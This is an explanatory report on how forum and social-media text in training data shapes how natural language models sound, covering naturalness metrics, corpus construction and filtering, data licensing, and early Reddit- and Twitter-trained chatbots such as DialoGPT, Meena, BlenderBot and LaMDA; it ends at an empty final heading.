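# Social-media text in language-model training: its effect on how natural models sound, and the effect of AI-generated posts on later models

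## How a language model acquires a style, and how naturalness is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, most of it from the web. Some of that writing comes from forums, comment threads and social networks, where people argue, joke and ask each other for help in informal language that rarely appears in books or news reports. It seems reasonable to expect that a model learns to sound like an ordinary person from this kind of text, but experiments are needed to test this. Such experiments have become harder because models now write some of the posts on these platforms, which can enter the training data of later models.

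Researchers have used the term "naturalness" for several different measurements, and a model can score well on one while failing another. Knowing how a model acquires a style makes these differences easier to see.

### Learning to predict, then learning to assist

A model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

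A language model picks up tone by learning to predict text, because the most likely next words depend on the context. After the question "Why is the sky blue?" in a forum thread, the next words might be "lol my kid asked me this yesterday, its basically the air scattering blue light more". In an encyclopedia, a sentence like "The colour of the sky results from the scattering of sunlight by molecules in the atmosphere" is much more likely. A model that gave the same continuation in both places would predict at least one of them badly, so training pushes it to learn both ways of writing and the clues that distinguish them. The web has plenty of both. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used labels from an automatic classifier to sort a large English web collection by type of text, and counted about 314 billion tokens from discussion forums and 695 billion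 from wikis and information sites.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave a range of models the first 500 words of texts from many genres. The base models continued the texts without any instruction. Models further trained as assistants tended to treat the passage as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, so the researchers had to tell them explicitly to continue in the same manner.

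In that further training, called post-training, developers show the base model instructions and example answers, and use ratings of its own answers to steer it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as helpful, polished, structured text that suits the raters' taste, a much narrower range than the text on the web. Post-training can therefore change which of its many styles a model uses by default, and may also weaken the others. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) found that post-trained models kept to a dense, noun-heavy style even when continuing informal speech.

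Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as replies from a single platform. (Post-training is technically a kind of fine-tuning, but "fine-tuning" usually refers to this narrower job.) Fine-tuning can make the model's style more like that of the chosen texts. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) reports that posts from fine-tuned models were closer to human posts than posts from models that were only prompted.

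### Register, and three senses of "natural"

Linguists would say that the forum answer and the encyclopedia entry differ in register. *Register, Genre, and Style*, by Biber and Conrad, defines a register as a variety of language that goes with a particular situation of use. They describe a register by its situation, the words and structures common in it, and the function that connects this language to the situation. Conversation, for example, is full of questions and of "I" and "you" because two people are present and talking to each other. Someone might end a chat with "Ok, see ya later", but a textbook would almost never end that way.

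Social-media posts are written, but much of their language resembles speech. *Exploring the language of Swedish social media* treats it as spoken-like, informal, unedited and non-standard. A Reddit exchange in the data of *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) shows many of these features. One comment asks "wow how did i not notice that", and the reply is "you were focusing on other things its understandable". Both comments are short and have no capital letters, and "its" is missing an apostrophe. The reply reassures a particular person and makes little sense without the comment above it. Slang, swearing, emojis and hashtags are common in other threads.

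Readers notice when a model's writing lacks humour or informality. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit discussion beside one that a model had written on the same topic, and asked which was real. Participants then explained what had given the models away. Among comments from the 58 participants who did best, 49% mentioned tone (a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour), 21% mentioned text that was too formal or polished, and 14% mentioned excessive politeness.

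Fluency, the plainest sense of "natural", means that sentences are well formed and coherent, and current models nearly always achieve it. Fluent text can still be wrong for its register. In a study by Reinhart and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote "The camaraderie was palpable", which is a good sentence and might pass in a novel. But the model used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, in a collection that ranged from academic articles to television scripts, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

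Text can also have humanlike grammar and still be unnatural. In the same study, the base versions of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, matched people's grammatical habits most closely, but they tended to repeat themselves. The smaller one wrote the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single document.

Variety across many outputs is the easiest sense of naturalness to overlook. If a program answered every online complaint with "ugh same", each reply would be fluent, suit the register and look normal on its own, but a few hundred together would look odd. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* describes a milder version, in which generated posts look plausible individually but can be recognized by patterns across the whole set. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, found that grammar varied less in model-written texts than in human ones in four of five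 registers, but more in spoken conversation.

### Human ratings

Researchers can test whether a text sounds human by asking people to score it or to pick the human text from a pair. Some scales are made for chatbots, such as the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, which records whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to the preceding conversation. In the Reddit experiment by Bouleimen and colleagues, 203 people made 1,205 choices between a real discussion and a generated one. They identified the real one 61% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing, and 56% of the time when Llama 3 70B had generated the other.

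A rater sees only one text, or a few, and so cannot tell what the model never writes. In a thought experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues, people might give any of a thousand replies to a comment. One model draws on all thousand, while another gives the same reply every time. The rater sees a plausible human reply from either model and can only guess whether a person wrote it, so both models pass.

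To fix this, they supplemented each sentence's typicality rating from 20 crowdworkers with the probability that the model assigned to the sentence. A simple classifier then used the two numbers to guess whether a person or the model had written it. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means the classifier did no better than chance and 0 means it was always right. If people often write sentences to which the model assigns very low probability, the classifier can use that to identify human writing, even when every sentence the model writes looks fine.

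They tried this on a model trained on 37.3 million comment-and-reply pairs from Reddit, and varied its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely words. At a temperature of 1.0, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it chooses likely words more often. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the quality score, which is based only on human ratings, from 0.56 to 0.92, but reduced the diversity score from 1.00 to 0.57. The overall score fell from 0.56 to 0.49, meaning that the model had become slightly easier to tell from people, even though the ratings alone would have shown a large improvement.

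People's direct judgments of variety can be unreliable. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers gave low diversity scores to sets of responses that were varied but badly written, and they had trouble judging sets of more than ten.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It needs no raters, only the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually occur:

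perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] )

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability of one token given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities together, taking the reciprocal and then taking the N-th root gives the same answer. For example, if each word in "see ya later" is one token, and a model gives "see" a probability of 1/8, "ya" 1/4 and "later" 1/2, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A model trained on encyclopedias might give the slang word "ya" a probability of only 1/256. That change alone lowers the product to 1/4,096 and raises the perplexity to 16.

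Perplexity on human-written text shows how well a model has absorbed a register. Researchers also measure perplexity on model-written text, where it has to be interpreted differently. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares a model's perplexity on its own output with its perplexity on human messages. If the first is low and the second is high, the model is consistent with itself but imitates the people poorly. Low perplexity also does not show that a person wrote the text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) used GPT-2, an older model, to score 200 samples, and perplexity was higher for the human texts (40.0) than for the machine texts (30.2), though both groups varied widely.

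Repetitive text can score very well on perplexity, so *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) pairs it with a count of distinct phrases. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) argues that perplexity is a poor measure of whether a text holds together as a whole, because it is calculated token by token. A good model can also get a terrible score. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a perfect model that loses the ability to produce just one sentence of the test set. Its perplexity becomes infinite, even though no reader would notice the loss.

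### Detectability

Researchers can train a classifier to distinguish machine-written text from human text, rather than asking people to do it. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models write one-sentence replies to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. They mixed these with an equal number of human replies, trained a classifier on part of the mixture and tested it on the rest, repeating the process three times with different random seeds. An accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance. The classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model and platform, and it was still 70–80% after the most advanced calibration methods the team tried.

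The classifier did much better than the human readers, who scored 61%. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of text, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap like this makes sense. The classifier trains on many labelled examples from the model it has to detect and can combine tendencies too faint to see in any one reply, whereas a reader gets only a few discussions, without labels.

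High accuracy in detecting AI-generated text doesn't show that the differences matter to anyone. On X, the number of hashtags and emojis was among the most useful clues, and a reader might not care about either. A model can also be hard to detect and still write differently from people. Pagan and colleagues found Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, an open Swiss model, among the harder models to detect, yet both were also among those that differed from people on the most categories of topic and emotion.

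The result also depends on the detector. Many studies use ready-made detectors and report the share of texts flagged as machine-written, which is not the same as accuracy. Anand and colleagues had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. This gap probably arises because Pangram responds mainly to the assistant style, not because base models write like people, since a classifier custom-trained by Pagan and colleagues detected base-model text too. A classifier that works on one kind of text may also be useless on another. Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers typically reached 93–98% accuracy on mixed genres, but the ones trained on base-model output dropped to 50% on scientific abstracts written by a different model.

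### Counting features and measuring variety

Counting linguistic features shows how model text differs from human text, which a classifier's output does not explain. Most of these studies use Douglas Biber's list of 66 or 67 features, such as contractions, passives, questions and types of clause, and compare how often they occur in human and model texts. Reinhart and colleagues split thousands of human texts into consecutive chunks of about 500 words, had models continue from the first chunk, and compared the result with the second chunk. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("evading the blows", "leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as the human writers.

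Biber groups linguistic features that tend to occur together into dimensions. The one that matters most for social media runs from "involved" language, with short words, present tense and frequent "you", to "informational" language, which is heavy with nouns. Milička and colleagues judge a model's shift along these dimensions against the differences between two halves of the same human text, because people's style also changes within a text. In their collection, the second halves of the English texts were on average more informational than the first halves.

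The counts cover only the features on the list. Biber's list does not include sarcasm, and a lack of sarcasm was part of what readers complained about most. Nieth and colleagues combine all the features into a single distance between model and human texts, but they warn that the model texts closest to human ones need not be fluent, accurate or convincing.

Lexical diversity measures how much the wording varies. The simplest version divides the number of different words by the total, so "see ya later see ya" scores 3/5. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers this ratio. A measure called MTLD corrects for length by estimating how many words a text runs, on average, before the ratio falls below a set level. In one group of creative texts in *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the models' average MTLD was about 191 and the human average 97, which indicates that the models varied their wording more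 within each text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) finds that people use a larger stock of words and phrases, and that models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection, against 870 times for people. Both findings can be true because MTLD is calculated within one text, while the phrase count covers thousands, so a model can avoid repeating itself within an essay but still write much the same essay for different people.

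Even a count across thousands of texts can mislead. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a model with one memorised reply for each comment would score well, because its replies would differ from comment to comment. To detect this, researchers have to draw several replies to the same comment and compare them, which is how *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* calculates diversity.

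Semantic diversity is how much meaning varies across a set of texts. To measure it, a separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher then calculates the average distance between the lists. Pagan and colleagues also use embeddings, but to measure how close a generated reply comes to what the real user said, which is a test of accuracy rather than variety. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an analysis of more than 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models make writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning unchanged. Embeddings may barely reflect this loss of stylistic variety, since "ok, see ya later" and "I look forward to seeing you later" mean nearly the same thing.

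## How social-media text enters training data

Before a model can train on a Reddit comment, a developer has to obtain it, separate it from the menus and ads on its page, judge whether it is worth keeping, remove duplicates, and decide how much of the final mix should come from sites like Reddit. Any of these steps can remove informal language. Two models described as trained on forum data may therefore have trained on very different text. The best-known dataset associated with Reddit was not built from Reddit comments.

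### Links from Reddit and text from Reddit

That dataset is WebText, which OpenAI assembled for GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes collecting the web pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had earned at least 3 "karma", the score that Reddit derives from users' votes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains the threshold as a rough sign that other users had found a link interesting, whether educational or funny. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly more than 8 million documents, about 40 GB of text. Reddit's users chose the pages, but the dataset did not include their discussion of the links.

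They mostly chose professional writing. OpenAI did not release the full dataset, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined an open replica called OpenWebText. Its largest sources were the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, and 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of its documents. Blogging platforms such as Tumblr also contributed, so the collection was not uniformly formal. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), the replica's builders discarded every document shorter than 128 tokens, which excludes most comments.

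Other developers have trained on the posts themselves. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents an open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its developers took 378 million Reddit posts, written between December 2005 and March 2023, from an archive called Pushshift. Reddit's data interface supplies submissions (the posts that open a discussion) and comments as separate but linked records, so a developer who uses them can tell who was replying to what without having to work it out from the layout of a web page.

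### Turning a forum page into text

Much forum text reaches models through Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages collected since 2007. An extraction program finds the main content of each page and discards the rest. Many of these programs look for something like an article, which a discussion page doesn't have. Newspaper, one of the two extractors used for WebText, can keep a single post from a thread and drop the rest, so a model may be trained on an answer without the question.

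*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well extractors recover the main content of web pages. Human annotators marked that content on 7,887 pages, including user comments and discussion threads. The researchers scored each extractor from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences its output shared with the annotators' version. Trafilatura, a popular extractor, scored 0.64 over all pages but 0.58 on forums and question-and-answer pages. Resiliparse, also widely used, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The team's own extractor, which uses a small language model to label each block of a page as content or clutter, fell from 0.82 to 0.77.

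So forum pages are extracted less accurately than most, and better software helps. The score barely measures whether a discussion stays in order, because most five-word sequences fall inside a single comment. An extractor could shuffle a thread of long comments and still score almost the same.

Posts can be kept in order with enough patience. In *Testimole-Conversational*, Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti (2026) built an open corpus of almost 30 billion words from Italian forums and Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. They often wrote a separate collection script for each forum, because sites split long threads across pages in different ways. Every post carries its thread's title, its position in the thread, the time of writing and a number standing for its author. A laptop from 2006 provided enough computing power, but the manual work would be hard to repeat for every forum on the web.

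### One thread in three formats

Even with a perfect record of a discussion, a developer must turn it into a single sequence of text for the model. This is awkward because online discussions branch. Suppose someone posts "my basil keeps dying, what am i doing wrong" (P). One person answers "too much water probably" (A), and the poster replies "i barely water it though" (A1). Someone else answers the original post with "needs more sun" (B).

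Soldaini and colleagues tried three ways of arranging such a tree:

| Format | What the model would receive |
|---|---|
| Atomic | Four unconnected documents: P, A, A1 and B |
| Partial thread | P on its own, A and A1 together as a dialogue, and B |
| Full thread | One document, with A and B indented under P, and A1 indented further under A |

Soldaini and colleagues trained models of about 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each format and compared them on standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. The atomic format gave the best results, and Dolma uses it. They suspect that the artificial formatting used to join comments interfered with learning, or that the assembled dialogues included too many short and repeated comments. They left both explanations for others to test.

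This was a sensible choice for a general-purpose corpus, but the benchmarks do not measure how well a model converses. A model that sees A1 alone can learn from it that people write "i barely water it though", in lower case and with no full stop, but not what kind of remark draws such a reply. The format that produced the best benchmark scores may therefore be worse for teaching replies, though the experiment cannot show whether it is.

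Other developers kept some of the context. Meta's developers used only the longest chain of comments in each thread for OPT, a model released in 2022. In the basil example, this would keep P, A and A1 in order and drop B. According to Soldaini and colleagues, this step shrank the Reddit data by 66%.

Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, found a way to keep every branch without repeating anything. When a language model predicts a token, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on the tokens that came before. Developers can block part of that earlier text with a "mask". For Falcon, a family of models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, the team wrote out each thread one branch at a time, here as P, A, A1, B, and masked whatever lay on a different branch:

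| While predicting | The model can use |
|---|---|
| A | P and the earlier part of A |
| A1 | P, A and the earlier part of A1 |
| B | P and the earlier part of B |

Without the mask, the model would treat "needs more sun" as a reply to "i barely water it though". The team also numbered positions by depth in the tree, so B has the same position after P as A does, even though A1 comes between A and B in the file. Sampling separate paths would have meant either training on P twice or leaving out a branch. Almazrouei and colleagues mention only cursory experiments with the technique, which found no benefit on benchmarks, though it looks well suited to learning how people reply to each other.

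### What the filters remove

Dolma's builders removed Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters (roughly 90 words) and submissions shorter than 400. These filters would have removed the entire basil thread and the exchange quoted earlier from the data of Hashimoto and colleagues ("wow how did i not notice that"). They also removed practically every quick joke, agreement or expression of sympathy on the site, and kept the posts and comments that most resemble essays.

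Dolma's Reddit portion also excludes comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread, where two people are most likely to be talking to each other. Further rules excluded deleted posts, posts marked as adult, text that a classifier flagged as toxic, and everything from a list of 26,123 banned or sexually explicit communities. Many of these rules have good reasons, but together they leave far less of Reddit's ordinary back-and-forth in the training data than a reader might expect from the name "Reddit".

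Dolma uses a different set of rules for web pages, one of which removes any paragraph that does not end in punctuation. This rule marked about 23% of the characters for removal, and models trained on the filtered text performed better on benchmarks and had lower perplexity. The rule is good at removing menus and fragments, but it would also remove "see ya later" if the writer left out the full stop.

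Other developers have used a trained classifier to judge quality, which makes the preference for formal prose harder to see. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt its filter from the published description. The filter is trained to distinguish approved texts (books, Wikipedia and the OpenWebText pages) from random web pages, and then gives any new document a probability of being "high quality". The researchers ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers, which vary a lot in style and come with information about where the writers live.

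Among 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored those that used "I", "we" or "you" about 5 percentage points lower, after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. Each doubling of length raised the score by about 9 points. If that pattern held for other writing, a 64-word piece would score about 26 points below an otherwise similar 512-word piece. The filter also gave higher average scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes.

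Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter on school newspapers rather than forum posts, but it would probably score a typical comment no higher, because comments tend to be short and full of "I" and "you". Reddit users' votes selected the links behind WebText, which then helped define the filter's standard, and those users' own writing would tend to fail it.

Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes training time and encourages models to memorise, but doing so can also hide how common some informal phrases are. The Dolma dataset omits exact repeats of whole paragraphs from web pages and of whole posts from Reddit, where users paste the same joke repeatedly. But thousands of forum users may also write "thanks, that worked" independently, and a filter that keeps one copy makes this very common reply look rare.

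### How much ends up in the mix

After filtering, the developer decides how many times to train the model on each source. Meta trained LLaMA, its 2023 model, on Wikipedia and books about twice but on most other text only once, which moved the balance further towards edited prose.

Almazrouei and colleagues compared the training-data mixtures of several models and grouped Reddit, Hacker News and StackOverflow as "conversational" sources. The table also includes Dolma, for which only Reddit counts as conversational.

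| Model or corpus | Total tokens | Conversational share | Conversational tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 780 billion | 50% | about 390 billion |
| Falcon | 3,500 billion | 5% | 168 billion |
| Dolma | 3,059 billion | 2.9% | 89 billion |
| LLaMA | 1,400 billion | 2% | about 28 billion |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion | 0% | none as a separate source |

PaLM, a Google model from 2022, is the outlier, with half of its mixture described in Google's paper as "social media conversations" in several languages. Falcon's share is a tenth of PaLM's, but its dataset is so much larger that it contains more than 40% as many conversational tokens. LLaMA's 2% comes entirely from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where people tend to write carefully. Dolma's figure is slightly uncertain because Soldaini and colleagues also put the Reddit portion at 80 billion tokens, which would be 2.6%.

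A zero in this table means that the developers did not add forums as a separate source. The training data may still include forum text, since Myntti and colleagues found plenty of it in ordinary web crawls, but the amount can't be determined from a list of sources. The shares are also a poor measure of how much conversation is in a model's training data. Dolma's Reddit documents average about 240 tokens, much longer than the replies people usually exchange.

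The companies behind the best-known models have disclosed much less. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the information that was public in 2024. Google listed "conversational data" among PaLM 2's sources but gave no proportion, though it had published PaLM's exact mix a year earlier. OpenAI said that GPT-4's data came from the internet and from third-party providers. They found almost nothing about Anthropic's Claude. Unless outsiders know how much forum text a closed model was trained on, how it was filtered and how threads were formatted, they cannot tell whether the model sounds informal because of that text in pretraining or because of something its developer did later.

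### Who controls access

Dolma's Reddit posts end in March 2023, and a similar collection would be harder to make now. Later that year Reddit cut off Pushshift's access and began charging for heavy use of its data interface. It then started selling the data for AI training. In its February 2024 filing for a stock-market listing, Reddit reported licensing agreements signed in January, worth $203 million in total and lasting two to three years. Google announced in February that it had gained access to Reddit's data interface, and OpenAI announced a similar partnership in May.

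Reddit has sued companies over unlicensed collection of its posts. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in California, alleging that the company's bots had accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputed the claims. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection firms, accusing them of obtaining Reddit posts through Google's search results, which blocking access to Reddit's own pages would not prevent.

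The corporate groups that own X and Meta's social networks also develop AI models, so they have less reason to sell posts to competitors. The terms of service X introduced in November 2024 allow it to train AI models on users' posts. In June 2025, it changed its developer agreement to forbid outside developers from using X's content to train large general-purpose models.

Meta's developers said in 2023 that they had kept data from the company's products out of Llama 2. In April 2025, however, Meta announced that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, who could object, but not on private messages. The documentation for Llama 4, released the same month, lists publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts among the training data, without giving their number.

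## Chatbots trained mainly on social-media conversations

Between 2011 and 2022, before general-purpose assistants became dominant, several research groups built chatbots trained mostly on public conversations from Twitter, Reddit and similar sites. Developers would no longer build a chatbot quite this way, but these systems are still useful evidence because their developers trained them on replies together with the messages that prompted them, then asked people how human the results seemed.

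### From Twitter to Reddit

The earliest of these systems treated replying as a kind of translation. Ritter, Cherry and Dolan (2011), in *Data-Driven Response Generation in Social Media*, trained translation software to turn posts into replies, using the first post and first reply from each of about 1.3 million Twitter conversations. They had noticed that replies often mirror posts. For example, one user wrote that a soup "smells gorgeous", and another answered, "I'll bet it looks delicious too!" Because a post and its reply often share words, standard translation software copied too much of the post. It repeated the soup post almost word for word, but ended it "and you smell gorgeous". The researchers fixed this by penalising replies that reused the post's words. Crowdworkers preferred the improved system's replies to those of real users in 15% of cases.

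Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained *DialoGPT*, a model with the same design as GPT-2, on 147 million Reddit exchanges totaling 1.8 billion words. Each training example followed a single chain of replies through a thread, so every reply came with the comment it answered. Judges then compared generated replies with real ones and chose which seemed more likely to come from a person. They chose the reply from the 345-million-parameter model 45% of the time and the real reply 50% of the time, and were undecided in the remaining cases.

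A second version wrote 16 candidate replies and kept the one from which another model could best predict the original comment. A reply like "lol true" does badly on this test because it could follow almost anything. Judges preferred this version's replies to those of real people, by 50% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because many of the real replies were erratic or relied on memes that the judges didn't know. One judge objected that "I was today years old when I realized this" did not seem human-like. A model that copied Reddit more faithfully might therefore have scored worse.

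### Meena and its metric

Google's Meena was much larger, with 2.6 billion parameters, and was trained only on conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media discussion, treating each message as a reply and up to seven earlier messages as its context. They filtered out links, likely bots, offensive messages and any message that occurred more than 100 times. The last rule probably removed stock replies even more thoroughly than Dolma's removal of duplicates, which kept one copy.

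They devised the Sensibleness and Specificity Average to score the replies. Crowdworkers first judge whether a reply makes sense in context. If it does, they judge whether it is specific to that context. Suppose someone says, "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" counts as sensible but not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" counts as both. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

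The second question is there to catch evasive chatbots. As a check, the team wrote a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". These are the results on a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations:

| | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial program | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

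The basic version of Meena scored 72% both on this test and when people chatted with it freely for at least 14 turns. In the free chats, DialoGPT scored 48% and people talking to each other scored 86%. DialoGPT had seemed nearly human when judges saw one reply at a time, but much less so here. Part of the difference may be because Google had to write its own code for choosing DialoGPT's words, since Microsoft had not released the original.

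The Sensibleness and Specificity Average is a poor measure of register. "I also enjoy tennis, particularly the matches of Roger Federer" would presumably score the same as the livelier reply, though hardly anyone would post it. When the team asked crowdworkers whether replies were "humanlike", their answers correlated closely with the metric across the chatbots tested. But several of those chatbots often failed to make sense, which would probably have affected the answers more than any differences in tone.

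Adiwardana and colleagues also trained versions of Meena with different numbers of layers, different architectures and different amounts of training. Versions with lower perplexity on unseen social-media conversations got higher human scores. A straight-line fit accounted for 93% of the variation in scores in free conversation (R² = 0.93) and 94% on the fixed test (R² = 0.94). They suggested that a human-level score might be within reach if they could lower perplexity further.

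The full version of Meena improved on the basic version without further training. It scored 79% in free conversation, seven points above the basic version and half-way to the human score. Limiting each choice to the 40 most likely tokens and changing the temperature added two points, and a rule that blocked replies repeating earlier turns added the other five. About a third of conversations with the basic version had contained such repetition towards the end. In one, Meena's replies kept repeating that it would love to go to Japan.

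### Scaling up on Reddit

In *Large Scale Multi-Actor Generative Dialog Modeling* (2020), Boyd, Puri and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia tested the effect of model size more directly and also tried to imitate individual users. They collected 10.3 million Reddit conversations of 5 to 15 turns. Before each reply, the model also received up to eight comments that the user it was imitating had posted elsewhere on the site. It picked up small habits from these comments. For example, when imitating a user who wrote "i" in lower case, the largest model produced "yeah but i only started playing it in december 2018".

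As the model grew from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters, perplexity on held-out Reddit conversations fell from 23.14 to 13.14 (or 13.24, according to the paper's detailed results). Raters then compared generated replies with real ones. They chose the more realistic reply and the one that better matched the user's past comments, and could also answer "both" or "neither". Each cell gives the share who chose the model, then the share who chose the real reply:

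| Parameters | More realistic | Closer to the user's style |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 32% – 34% | 38% – 40% |
| 774 million | 31% – 35% | 40% – 39% |
| 1.2 billion | 32% – 37% | 40% – 40% |
| 8.3 billion | 37% – 40% | 42% – 38% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain in realism as 31% to 37%. The 31% appears to come from a model of 355 million parameters that had no access to users' past comments, so that comparison changes both model size and access to past comments. In the table's like-for-like comparison, raters chose the largest model more often than the smallest, but they also chose the real replies more often. Both figures rose because raters were less likely to answer "both" or "neither", and the gap in realism between them went from two points to three. The style ratings are better evidence of progress, since the largest model overtook the real users, though Boyd and colleagues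 call their comparisons with real replies rather noisy.

### The effect of a little fine-tuning

Facebook's BlenderBot provides the clearest comparison between social-media pretraining alone and the same pretraining followed by fine-tuning on other dialogues. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, pretrained models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, each with the thread preceding it. They considered this text useful but noisy, and noted that Reddit threads are group discussions rather than conversations between two people. So they fine-tuned the models on four sets of dialogues that crowdworkers had written to show personality, empathy and knowledge. These contain about 460,000 utterances, roughly one for every 3,000 Reddit comments.

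Crowdworkers evaluated the models by comparing whole conversations. They said which speaker sounded more human and which they would prefer to talk to for a long time.

| BlenderBot version | Sounded more human than Meena | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, Reddit only | 56% | 53% | 36% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 46% | 50% | 21% |
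| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned | 66% | 67% | 45% |

Fine-tuning helped on every question. The third row shows the same fine-tuned model without a rule that forced every reply to be at least 20 tokens long. Surprisingly, removing that rule hurt the results more than removing the fine-tuning did. Replies averaged 21 tokens with the rule and under 10 without it, compared with 18 when people talked to each other. Short replies came across as dull or uninterested.

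Roller and colleagues did not believe that the 49% in the second row showed near-parity with people. The conversations lasted only 14 turns, began with "Hi!" and rarely got past small talk, and the judges saw each one separately. Across 100 of them, the fine-tuned model used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, against 6 in the same amount of human conversation, and "lot of fun" 39 times against none. It also tended to claim that it had a dog if the other person did. These habits are hard to notice in a single chat, so the ratings did not reflect the lack of variety, as in the thought experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues. A version trained to avoid overused phrases sounded more human than Meena 70% of the time, but people were less keen to talk to it than to the original.

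Google's next system, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on a wider range of text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that half of its 1.56 trillion words of pretraining data were dialogues from public forums. The rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and sites about programming. For fine-tuning, crowdworkers chatted with the model, and others labelled its replies as sensible, specific, interesting or unsafe. The model learned to predict these labels, so it could write several candidate replies, discard those it rated unsafe and send the best one left. The team also used the predicted labels to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the pretraining dialogues, and trained the model to write similar replies.

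On the same fixed conversations that Google had used for Meena, fine-tuning raised the share of sensible replies from 80.2% to 92.3% and the share of specific replies from 49.8% to 79.0%. The labelled data used for fine-tuning was less than 0.001% of the size of the pretraining data. The fine-tuned model could also consult a search system, but a version without it did about as well on both measures. Increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters without fine-tuning added less than four percentage points to either measure, and the smallest fine-tuned model gave specific replies far more often than the largest model without fine-tuning.

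One example shows what this tuning could remove. The researchers had the model play Mount Everest, and a user asked how tall it was. The pretrained version replied that it was the highest peak on Earth, then added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The fine-tuned version replied that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level, which is more helpful but sounds less like a forum post.

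### Was the social-media text responsible?

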